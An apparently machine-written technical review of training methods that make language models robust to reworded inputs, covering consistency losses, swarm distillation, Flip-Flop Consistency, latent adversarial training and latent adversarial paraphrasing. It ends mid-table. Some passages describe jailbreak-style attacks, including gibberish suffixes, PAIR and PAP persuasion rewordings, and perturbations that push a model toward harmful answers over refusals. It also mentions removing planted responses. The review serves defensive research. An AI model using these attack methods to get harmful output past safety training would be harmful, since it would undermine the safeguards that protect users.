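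The attacks all altered images rather than rewording text. In the main experiment, an attacker with access to the model's weights adjusted an image in small steps until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. The defence was an instruction to trust a correct text description over the image, with the description repeated up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed for three models of similar design.

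| Adversarial training | Large alterations allowed, no defence | Five repetitions | Small alterations allowed, no defence | Five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | over 100 | over 100 |

Repeating a description in the prompt more than doubled the work needed to attack the most robust model but barely affected the untrained one. The lightly trained model also benefited when the alterations to the image were smaller, which kept it closer to ordinary training data. Both patterns fit the hypothesis, but the test used repeated text and not reasoning.

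In a second experiment, which is closer to reasoning, the same models labelled 200 altered images, either immediately or after describing each one. Describing the images raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as significant. The largest gain exceeds the smallest by only nine images, which is weak evidence that adversarial training increased the benefit of describing the images.

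Results from InternVL 3.5, a model trained for long reasoning, provide better support. Thousands of reasoning tokens substantially improved its accuracy on the altered images, but only after the researchers had adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images. Versions whose training put the most weight on robustness gained less from longer reasoning, perhaps because training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Adversarial training and longer reasoning can therefore strengthen each other or overlap, and a developer has to test them together to find out which.

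It is unclear how far this applies to paraphrases. A fluent paraphrase already resembles a language model's training text, so the hypothesis predicts that reasoning should help without special training, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the shorter puzzles. Robust training should help most with wordings rare in the training data. Developers can also train the reasoning itself, by fine-tuning on worked examples about paraphrases or by consistency training. But if a model understands a reworded request and its rules don't determine whether to answer, making the input more familiar would not resolve the ambiguity.

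## Does fine-tuning on reworded examples help?

Developers can fine-tune a model on several wordings of each example, which avoids adding work to every answer. Any fine-tuning can make a model's answers more uniform, so a fair test compares training on several wordings with the same amount of training on one wording. A model may also learn the habits of whoever wrote its training paraphrases, so the test paraphrases should come from a different source.

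### Data augmentation

In data augmentation, developers write new wordings of a training question and pair each with the original answer. The training procedure stays the same.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on reworded instructions, using 700 language tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning used 100 inputs per task with the original instruction. The augmented version combined 10 inputs per task with 10 wordings of the instruction, which gave the same amount of data. Vicuna models and ChatGPT wrote the training wordings. GPT-4 wrote the test wordings, for 56 other tasks, and judged how often a model's answers to two wordings agreed.

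| Model | No fine-tuning (% agreement) | One wording | Ten wordings | Ten wordings, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 83.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 79.6 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 57.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 71.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 81.0 |

Training on extra wordings raised agreement by 1 to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and the answers also matched the reference answers slightly better. For Llama-2-7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for nine-tenths of the total improvement over the untrained model. Comparing only the untrained model with the augmented one would have wrongly attributed all of that improvement to the paraphrases.

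With the total amount of data fixed, Vicuna-13B did better with 10 wordings per task than with one, but its performance declined with 20 or 30. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller number of inputs per task.

The last column adds a stage of preference training. The model answers each input under all the wordings, then grades its own answers against the reference: 0 for the wrong kind of answer, 1 for the right kind but incorrect, and 2 for correct. Training makes the answers graded 2 more likely than the rest. When the model answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, the two answers form a pair for training. The results depend on the grader, though. When Vicuna-13B graded answers without first-stage training, the final model matched the reference answers less well after preference training than before it.

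### Penalising disagreement

Augmentation treats two wordings as separate examples, and nothing in the training compares them. A paired loss does. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the general form:

loss = the average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of it (such as two wordings), f is the output or hidden state the developer wants to match, and d measures the distance between the two values of f.

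One common measure for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same answers:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over answers of P(answer) × ln( P(answer) / Q(answer) )

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under wording A and 0.3 under wording B:

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

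KL(B‖A) = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

The result depends on the direction. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average M, which here gives "yes" a probability of 0.6:

JS(A, B) = ½ KL(A‖M) + ½ KL(B‖M) ≈ ½ (0.226 + 0.184) ≈ 0.205

JS never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, whereas KL has no upper limit, so a few extreme pairs can dominate a KL penalty.

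Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, used this loss to fine-tune models for voice assistants:

loss = λ₁ × error on the original + λ₂ × error on the reworded version + λ₃ × JS

The λs set the weight of each part. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to output the intent (set an alarm) and the details (the time and the date). Altered wording made the models less accurate, and the method recovered on average 59% of the lost accuracy on intents and 69% on details. It also beat augmentation while using a tenth as many added examples. These averages cover synonyms, paraphrases and oronyms (phrases that sound alike but mean different things), so they don't measure the improvement on paraphrases alone.

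The penalty is also cruder for paraphrases than for single-word changes. Because the two outputs can differ in length, Qiang and colleagues average the token probabilities over each output and compare the averages. Two outputs with the same tokens in a different order could therefore incur no penalty, and only the ordinary error terms would distinguish them.

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) used instructions that 36 graduate students wrote for 75 tasks. Models consistently did worse on instructions that were not in their training data. A penalty on differing outputs reduced this drop in performance consistently but modestly.

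A consistency penalty is risky on its own, because a model that gives the same answer to every question incurs no penalty. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports this failure in MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about chest X-rays. For one image, the model favoured "yes" by about 6,300 to 1 when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but favoured "no" by about 2 to 1 when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" The researchers then trained it only to reduce the KL divergence between its answers to paraphrased questions, averaged over both directions. It soon answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

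Adding the correct answers to the loss prevented the collapse. After training on 500 pairs of wordings, the model changed its answer on 7 of 158 test questions, down from 23, and got 130 right, down from 133. On X-rays from a different dataset, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. This tests new images more than a new paraphraser, since the researchers used the same paraphrase benchmark for both datasets. They report no run with only the correct answers in the loss, but giving those answers more weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests that the penalty contributed something.

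### Pulling hidden states together

Contrastive training makes the hidden states for two wordings more alike while keeping those for different examples apart. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, use this loss alongside the ordinary one:

loss = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + the sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over other examples ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the hidden states for two wordings of the same example, s⁻ is the similarity to a different example, and τ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss changes with similarity. If s⁺ is 0.9 and there is one other example, with s⁻ at 0.8, the exponents are 18 and 16 and the loss is about 0.13. If the model gave every input the same hidden state, the loss would be ln 2, about 0.69, so this collapse no longer minimises the loss.

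Yan and colleagues contrasted examples that shared an instruction but had different inputs and answers. Contrasting examples from different tasks taught the model little, because their hidden states were already far apart.

Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open model, on instruction templates written by people, and tested it on instructions from a separate benchmark. Average accuracy was 2.5 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The training varied instructions only by rewording them, but accuracy also rose on instructions with misspelt words, substituted words or random strings at the end. The researchers single out the gains on these three kinds of change, so the gain on paraphrased instructions was probably smaller. The test used new instructions, but only for tasks included in the training.

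Developers can also match hidden states without contrasting examples. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes this for wrapped prompts, including ones meant to draw out harmful answers.

### Swarm distillation

All the experiments so far used correct answers. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their method, swarm distillation, puts an unlabelled input into two wordings, takes the model's answer to one as the target, and trains the model to give that answer to the other. Each wording is used both to produce targets and to train the model.

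They tested the method on T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and combined its predictions across wordings. Accuracy rose on 9 of 11 datasets, including by 10.6 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On the two datasets where they varied the amount of training data, ten unlabelled inputs were enough for a clear gain.

To limit the risk of collapse, Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and monitored Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

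κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa compares P, the observed agreement between wordings, with Pₑ, the agreement expected if each wording drew its answers at random in the overall proportions. If 95% of all answers are "yes", Pₑ is 0.905, so 90.5% agreement gives a kappa of zero. The researchers kept the version of the model from just before kappa began its final decline. On WSC, a test of what pronouns refer to, this rule selected a version that lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 58.3%, although an earlier version had beaten the model before fine-tuning.

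Swarm distillation has another weakness, which Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, explain with a short proof. Let q₁ to q_K be the answer distributions for K wordings, q̄ their average, and p the distribution that the model is learning for one of the wordings. Then:

(1/K) × the sum of KL(qᵢ‖p) = KL(q̄‖p) + a constant

Learning from all the wordings therefore means learning from their average, however good each one is. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and the model gives it probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05 under five wordings. The model is right for three of the five, but the average is 0.49. If training moved all five probabilities to the average, the model would answer "no" every time.

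Cao and colleagues found that swarm distillation made models more consistent but lowered their overall performance. When Hejabi and colleagues later ran it on a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model's answers to different wordings of the same prompt agreed slightly less than before.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues' own method also needs no correct answers for its training examples, but it learns from the majority answer and from the wordings that support it most confidently. It handles each example as follows:

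1. The model scores every listed answer under every wording, and the top-scoring answer is that wording's vote.
2. An answer with more than half the votes becomes the label. If no answer has a strict majority, the method skips the example.
3. For each wording that voted for the label, the method calculates a margin: the log-probability of the label minus that of the best other answer.
4. If the vote is unanimous and the median margin is large, the model trains on the label, with a small JS penalty to bring the wordings closer still.
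5. Otherwise, the most confident majority wordings form a target group. The model trains on the label under every wording, with a JS penalty within the group and a KL penalty that pulls each remaining wording towards the group's average.

This example uses the same five wordings and the researchers' settings for WinoGrande, a dataset with five wordings and two possible answers. For simplicity, we assume each answer is one token and the two answers' probabilities sum to one.

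| Wording | Probability of "yes" | Vote | Margin | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | yes | 2.20 | target group |
| B | 0.80 | yes | 1.39 | target group |
| C | 0.60 | yes | 0.41 | pulled towards the group |
| D | 0.10 | no | – | pulled towards the group |
| E | 0.05 | no | – | pulled towards the group |

"Yes" has three votes of five, so it becomes the label. The settings limit the target group to two wordings, whose average is 0.85. Wording C voted with the majority, but it is uncertain, so the method pulls it up along with D and E. The loss has three parts:

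error on the label = the mean of −ln(probability of "yes") ≈ 1.23

JS penalty within the group = 0.15 × 0.010 ≈ 0.0015

KL penalty on the rest = 0.156 × 1.06 ≈ 0.17

The weight of 0.156 comes from a formula that gives larger values when the group gives the label a much higher probability than the other wordings do. This loss pushes all five wordings towards "yes", whereas swarm distillation would move them towards 0.49. If the right answer were "no", the same steps would train the model to stop giving its two correct responses.

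The method in effect trains the model to give the answer that a majority vote across paraphrases would select. After training, the model answers a user's wording in a single run, without generating paraphrases or counting votes.

The label accounts for 88% of the loss in this example, and the experiments suggest that it also produces most of the effect of fine-tuning in practice. The table gives average changes for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets, each with 4 to 15 wordings. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both false positives and missed cases.

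| Training method | Agreement between wordings (points) | Mean F1 (points) | Standard deviation of F1 across wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The extra penalties added about half a point of F1 and nothing to agreement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by similar amounts with the full method.

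Results varied widely between datasets. More than half of the average gain in F1 came from HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a text, and one set of sentence-pair questions. Scores fell slightly on WSC and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On WiC, the untrained model's votes had a strict majority for 99.6% of validation examples, but the majority labels had an F1 of only 1.2, probably because the model almost always answered "no".

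The opposite happened on HellaSwag. The majority labels had an F1 of 37.8 on validation data, yet the trained model reached 70.3 on the test, so it had learned more than to copy the majority vote. The wrong labels may have been scattered and partly cancelled each other out, while the right ones followed a pattern.

Hejabi and colleagues used correct answers to choose which version of each model to keep, so a developer without an answer key could not follow the whole procedure.

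The gains carried over to other datasets. Across 80 pairs of training and test datasets, F1 rose in 74 and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. The researchers had left out three datasets as training sources because the method worked poorly on them, which inflates these figures. The method also helped on wordings withheld from training. On four datasets, the researchers trained on 5 or 10 templates and tested on 5 others, and F1 and agreement generally improved with more training templates.

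All the templates came from one public collection, though, so the study tested new wordings from a familiar source. The method also needs a fixed list of answers to vote on, and Hejabi and colleagues did not test open-ended answers or rewordings designed to cause errors.

### Training a model to paraphrase before answering

The RoParQ benchmark comes with a training method that uses the model's written reasoning. Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it without changing its meaning, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. Spread, again calculated from Choi's consistency scores, measures how much accuracy varies between wordings.

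| Model and questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 0.220 | 0.162 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 0.158 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 0.139 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8 | 68.5 | 0.264 | 0.201 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4 | 40.5 | 0.151 | 0.163 |
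| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2 | 95.1 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, but on mathematics Llama lost five points of accuracy and Mistral became less consistent. Llama's results are also hard to interpret because the way Choi selected the questions means almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent. Qwen's spread on general knowledge fell by 5%, which is about what its higher accuracy alone would produce.

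Choi prompted the fine-tuned models, but not the untuned ones, to paraphrase the question first, so some of the improvement may come from that extra step at inference. Testing the untuned models with the same paraphrasing prompt would show how much. The results also don't show whether the gains would hold with a new paraphraser, because the same two models wrote the rewordings for both training and testing.

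### Paraphrasers not seen in training

The widest test of transfer is a small fine-tuning study in *Hallucination-R1*. The researchers used their error-seeking generator to paraphrase questions from the training part of SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases and their correct answers. For the test, four models each wrote eight paraphrases of every question. Three of these models had written none of the training data. A judge model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning.

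The table gives the share of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly in every remaining wording, which is its worst-case performance. PopQA is a second set of factual questions, which the researchers did not use in training.

| Writer of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before (%) | After (%) | PopQA, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training generator | 6.1 | 16.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
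| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 12.9 |

On SimpleQuestions, the gains were slightly larger on paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B than on those by the generator used for training, so the fine-tuned model had evidently not just learned one paraphraser's style. The gains on PopQA were smaller, at 3 to 5 points, but also similar for all four paraphrasers.

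Average accuracy over individual paraphrases rose by only 1 to 5 points, and the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording fell by 1 to 6 points. On SimpleQuestions, with paraphrases from the generator used in training, that share fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Of the questions the model answered correctly in at least one wording, it answered about a sixth correctly in every wording before training and nearly half afterwards. Training thus made the model more reliable on facts it could already sometimes recall, but it lost some answers that it had got right in only one or a few wordings.

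The study lacks the control that Zhao and colleagues used, a model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording. Training on short factual answers could by itself make the model's answers more consistent, for instance by teaching it the answer format used in the dataset. The study also didn't train a model on ordinary paraphrases, so the results don't show whether deliberately difficult ones help more.

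The researchers also did not search for new rewordings that defeat the fine-tuned model. They had trained their generator against Qwen2.5-3B, whereas an adaptive attacker would train one against the defended model. The results therefore support fine-tuning as protection against ordinary users' varied wordings, including wordings from a new source, but do not show how well it would withstand a new search.

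## How does adversarial training inside the network work?

Fine-tuning on reworded examples can only use the wordings that someone has written. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the input on which the current model does worst and trains the model on that input. The objective has one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in N(x) of loss( f_θ(x′), y ) ]

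θ is the model's weights, x is an input with desired answer y, and N(x) is the set of permitted altered versions x′ of x. The loss is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. For a paraphrase attack, N(x) would contain every rewording of x, and the inner maximum would select the one with the highest loss. Training alternates between searching for this worst x′ with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on it.

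With images, the search is fairly easy because pixels are numbers, so the gradient of the loss shows which small changes raise it fastest. Words can't change by small amounts. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5²⁰ versions, about 95 trillion, from word swaps alone. The search also has to be repeated as the weights change. R2D2, which trains a model against gibberish suffixes, needs over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *MixAT* (2025).

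This problem first arose in research on small text classifiers. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) describes several attempts to avoid the search through words. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT add small perturbations to the vectors that represent the tokens, but the perturbed vectors may not resemble those of any real text. ASCC and DNE therefore require each perturbed vector to be a weighted average of the vectors of a word's synonyms, which keeps it within their convex hull. Like many certified defences, these two methods depend on knowing the attacker's synonyms in advance. In Wang and Lin's tests, perturbing token vectors freely gave little protection, and less than methods that only made the classifiers less confident. Under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words, the classifier BERT labelled 6.6% of film-review sentences correctly without a defence and 8.7% after PGD training.

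### Perturbing the hidden states

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, makes the changes further inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into a part f, which runs up to a chosen layer, and a part g, which does the rest. The inner search becomes:

maximise over δ: loss( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

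The perturbation δ is a set of numbers added to the hidden states, ‖δ‖ is its length, and ε is the longest length allowed. One round of training works like this:

1. Run the model on x up to the chosen layer and add a small δ to the hidden states.
2. Finish the run, calculate the gradient of the loss, and move δ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. A perturbation of (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of 2 turns it into (1.2, 1.6).
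4. After several repetitions, hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The search in steps 2 and 3 is called projected gradient descent. The perturbation stands in for inputs that the developer hasn't thought of, and nobody expects a real attacker to edit hidden states.

This could help with paraphrases for a simple reason. Suppose the hidden states of every paraphrase of x lay within distance ε of the hidden states of x. The worst perturbation within ε would then be at least as bad as the worst paraphrase, so a model that handled every such perturbation would also handle every paraphrase, without anyone having to find the paraphrases.

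The argument depends on ε being large enough. However, Casper and colleagues note that perturbations can reach hidden states that no real input could produce, and training with a large ε may cause a model to lose useful behaviour in order to defend against them. Adding δ to the original's hidden states also can't exactly reproduce those of a paraphrase with more tokens, because each layer has one vector per token.

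Casper and colleagues compared LAT with perturbing token vectors and with adding random perturbations of the same size. LAT usually gave a better trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness, but the gains on text were small. On adversarial texts written by people to fool a classifier, LAT improved their summary measure of the trade-off by about 1% more than perturbing token vectors did. They also tried to remove responses they had planted in Llama-2-7b-chat. LAT did better than perturbing token vectors with one training dataset and worse with the other, and all three methods strengthened the planted responses under some settings. They describe LAT as less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They also find the size of a perturbation hard to interpret, which matters a great deal for paraphrases.

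The perturbation can also aim at a particular bad output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this for harmful requests. For a request with a harmful answer r and a refusal c, their perturbation minimises:

−log P(r) − log( 1 − P(c) )

The perturbation makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to do the reverse, and includes harmless conversations so that the model stays useful. The perturbation applies only to the prompt's tokens, usually at four evenly spaced layers. Leaving out the target answer worked about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. The benefit of having a target is hard to carry over to awkwardly worded everyday questions, because they have no single bad answer to aim at.

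### Latent adversarial paraphrasing

Fu and Barez point out that nothing in LAT makes a perturbation preserve the meaning of the query. Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), swaps the roles of loss and length:

LAT: maximise the loss, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

LAP: maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

J₀ is the loss on the desired answer without the perturbation, and J_δ is the loss with it. In LAP, ε limits the change in loss, not the length of δ. The method favours a longer δ because Fu and Barez had found that bad paraphrases tend to lie further from the original query. It limits the change in loss to preserve the meaning, since they reason that a rewording with the same meaning will not usually raise the loss by much.

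Shrinking δ enforces a limit on its length, but it can't enforce a limit on the loss so directly. Fu and Barez instead fold the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a positive number that sets the price of breaking the limit:

L(δ, λ) = −‖δ‖ + λ( |J_δ − J₀| − ε )

The inner loop changes δ to make L smaller and λ to make it larger. While the loss stays within the limit, the bracket is negative, so λ shrinks and δ is freer to grow. Once the loss passes the limit, λ grows until it becomes worthwhile to bring the loss back down. The two updates are:

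δ ← δ − η × (gradient of L with respect to δ)

log λ ← log λ + α × λ × ( J_δ − J₀ − ε )

The step sizes are η and α. Updating log λ keeps λ positive, and the extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule. The published update for λ omits the absolute value, so a perturbation that lowered the loss by more than ε would break the limit but reduce λ.

After a set number of these steps, the outer loop holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower J_δ. Each training example goes through this adversarial procedure with probability p and through ordinary supervised fine-tuning otherwise. LAP needs only queries with good answers, not written paraphrases. Fu and Barez mainly used Llama-3-8b and Mistral-7b-v0.3, which they trained for one pass through a public set of instructions and preferred answers.

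### One step with small numbers

Take a hidden state with only two numbers, and suppose that near it the loss is:

J_δ = 1.00 + 0.5 × δ₁

Only δ₁, the change to the first number, affects the answer. Let ε = 0.04, λ = 2, η = 0.05 and α = 5, and suppose earlier steps have reached δ = (0.12, 0.16). Its length is 0.20 and the loss is 1.06, which is 0.02 over the limit. The next update to δ is:

gradient of −‖δ‖ = −(0.12, 0.16) / 0.20 = (−0.6, −0.8)

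gradient of the penalty = 2 × (0.5, 0) = (1.0, 0)

new δ = (0.12, 0.16) − 0.05 × (0.4, −0.8) = (0.10, 0.20)

The perturbation has grown to a length of 0.224, while the loss has fallen to 1.05. It did this by moving away from the direction that affects the answer and further along the one that doesn't. The loss is still 0.01 over the limit, so λ rises:

log λ = log 2 + 5 × 2 × 0.01, which gives λ ≈ 2.21

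If the inner loop stops here, the model trains on the desired answer with (0.10, 0.20) added to its hidden state. If the weight update reduces the slope from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss with this perturbation falls from 1.05 to 1.03. The model is then less sensitive to changes in the first direction, so the hidden state can move 0.133 in that direction before reaching the limit, up from 0.08.

The example also shows a weakness of maximising the perturbation's length subject to a limit on the loss. Since δ₂ has no effect on the loss, the perturbation can grow along it indefinitely, and the model learns nothing from training on that part. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers and presumably many such directions, which this method favours. LAT instead looks for directions that increase the loss.

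### Ablations and side effects

Fu and Barez removed parts of the method in turn, using Llama-3-8b and RobustAlpacaEval. The table gives win-rates in percent.

| Version | Original wording | Best wording | Worst wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | 10.21 | 53.39 | 4.98 | 17.94 |
| No limit on the loss (λ fixed at 0) | 10.42 | 45.81 | 1.56 | 16.68 |
| Both kinds of training on every example | 14.52 | 48.55 | 4.67 | 17.49 |
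| Adversarial training only | 5.04 | 46.44 | 0.30 | 11.42 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is necessary because without it the model only learns to answer with a perturbation present, but the test has none.

The evidence for limiting the loss is weaker than it looks in the table. Removing the limit lowered the worst-case win-rate by 3.4 points, but LAP's worst-case win-rate with the same base model was 1.99% in the paper's main comparison, 3 points lower than in this table. Fu and Barez don't explain the difference. The test used only 100 requests and sampled the answers, so a few answers going the other way could account for either gap.

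The third row is also ambiguous. Fu and Barez label it p = 0 and describe it as using every example for both kinds of training, but in their published algorithm p = 0 means that no example goes through the adversarial procedure. If the code followed the algorithm, this row is ordinary fine-tuning, and LAP's worst-case advantage over it is 0.31 points.

Fu and Barez applied the perturbation at different layers of Mistral-7b-v0.3 and found that the choice of layer made little difference to the average win-rate. Layer 12 gave the highest best-case win-rate and layer 20 the highest average. They plotted only the best-case and average win-rates, so the result doesn't show which layer is best for the worst-case win-rate, which LAP is meant to improve.

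LAP did not visibly harm general ability. Across six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, Llama-3-8b averaged 59.86% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.43% after LAP, while Mistral went from 58.72% to 58.36%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, were 4.69 and 4.67. Llama's average was lower after LAT, at 56.95%, but the whole fall came from one set of easy science questions, where accuracy dropped from 80.30% to 62.84%. The other five scores moved by less than a point, so something may have gone wrong with that test.

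Fu and Barez also applied direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, after LAP and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training before preference training | Original wording (%) | Best wording (%) | Worst wording (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.95 | 60.95 | 4.83 | 24.61 |
| LAP | 23.16 | 71.20 | 5.12 | 31.53 |

This is LAP's largest reported gain in average win-rate, at nearly 7 points, and it shows that later preference training needn't erase the benefit. But the result is odd for a robustness method, because the worst case rose by only 0.29 points while the best rose by more than 10, widening the gap between them from 56 to 66 points. The win-rate on the original wording also barely improved. Here LAP seems to have helped the model write better answers to some paraphrases without making bad answers any rarer.

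### Does a small change in loss preserve meaning?

LAP treats a perturbation as a paraphrase if it hardly changes the loss on the desired answer. Fu and Barez tried limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on this change. The loss is normally an average over the answer's tokens, so a rise of 0.10 means the geometric mean of their probabilities falls by about 10%.

A perturbation can stay within such a limit and still change the prompt's meaning. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Louvre?" are different questions with the same answer, and a model that knows both facts will have a low loss on "Paris" for either. Long answers leave even more room for such changes because the loss is averaged over all the tokens. If changing one important detail of the request cuts the probability of one token in a 200-token answer from 0.9 to 0.016, that token's loss rises by about 4, but the average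 rises by only 0.02. During training, the model also predicts each token using the correct tokens before it, so much of the answer stays predictable even if the prompt has become unclear.

The assumption is even weaker in the other direction. A paraphrase can keep its meaning and still raise the loss a lot because the model handles its wording poorly. A defence most needs to cover these paraphrases, but the limit excludes them. Fu and Barez support their assumption with earlier research on how paraphrasing usually affects perplexity, but worst-case performance depends on unusual wordings. One could easily test the assumption by measuring the loss on the desired answer for real paraphrases, good and bad, and for prompts whose meaning has changed, then checking whether any value of ε separates the paraphrases from the changed prompts.

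The behaviour of λ gives an estimate of how much the perturbations raised the loss. During the inner loop on Llama-3-8b, the average λ rose when ε was 0.01 and fell when ε was 0.10. Given the update rule, the average rise in loss was probably between 0.01 and 0.10, so the outer loop was training the model on inputs it already handled almost as well as the originals. This may still help, since even a slight shift in probability can change an answer, but it is mild compared with training on the worst wording.

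The perturbations also look small. Their average length stayed below about 0.35 after eight steps on Llama-3-8b, while the original queries and their worst paraphrases were roughly 10 to 35 apart in the hidden states of Llama-2-13b-chat. If the two scales were comparable, LAP's perturbations would cover only the first few percent of the distance to a real paraphrase.

LAP's perturbation lengths and the paraphrase distances may not be comparable, because the models differ and hidden states grow at different rates in different networks. The paraphrase distances come from the last token at layer 20, whereas a LAP perturbation can be applied at another layer and change more than one token. Liu and Chu also found that distances between prompts grow from layer to layer, so a length of 0.35 could be substantial in an early layer and trivial in a later one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak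 Mitigators* (2026) describes a LAT set-up that allows perturbations of length up to 6.0 at the token vectors and three later layers, with 16 steps to find them. This limit is much larger than LAP's but still below the measured distances between paraphrases.

The limit on the loss also had little effect on the length of the perturbations. Fu and Barez found that the length kept growing over the eight steps at about the same rate for all three values of ε. If the limit had restricted this growth, a tighter limit should have slowed it. One explanation is that λ stayed near 0.1 throughout, which makes the penalty weak compared with the pull towards greater length. Another is that the perturbation grew mostly in directions that don't affect the answer, like δ₂ in the example. Either way, the number and size of the steps probably determined the final length more than the requirement to preserve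 meaning did.

Another way to tie a perturbation to real text is to base its limit on how hidden states vary. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and Sheshadri and colleagues argue that a limit on length alone doesn't account for this. In one experiment to make a model forget the Harry Potter books, they measured how hidden states varied across passages from the books and generic rewrites of them, then rescaled the limit to match. They hoped the perturbations would then preserve meaning while hiding the link to the books. The model forgot less thoroughly but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler rescaling, neuron by neuron, and found no clear difference.

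### Starting from real rewordings

A more direct remedy is to begin with text that someone could actually send. In *MixAT*, another language model first rewords a harmful request, and the training procedure then adds a perturbation to the token vectors of the new wording. The set of permitted changes becomes:

N(x) = all x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The search for δ is still fast, but in a configurable share of training batches it starts from a real rewording of the request instead of the original. The rewordings come from PAP, a method that applies persuasion strategies. These often add reasons or context, so the rewordings are partly wrapped prompts rather than strict paraphrases.

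The comparison below uses Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with little safety training. All columns except the last give attack success rates in percent. PAIR is the prompt-revising attack that Ji and colleagues also used. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one tested attack succeeded. The last column is the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered, so low values mean the model refuses too often.

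| Training | PAP rewordings | PAIR | Gibberish suffix | Any attack | Harmless requests answered (%) |
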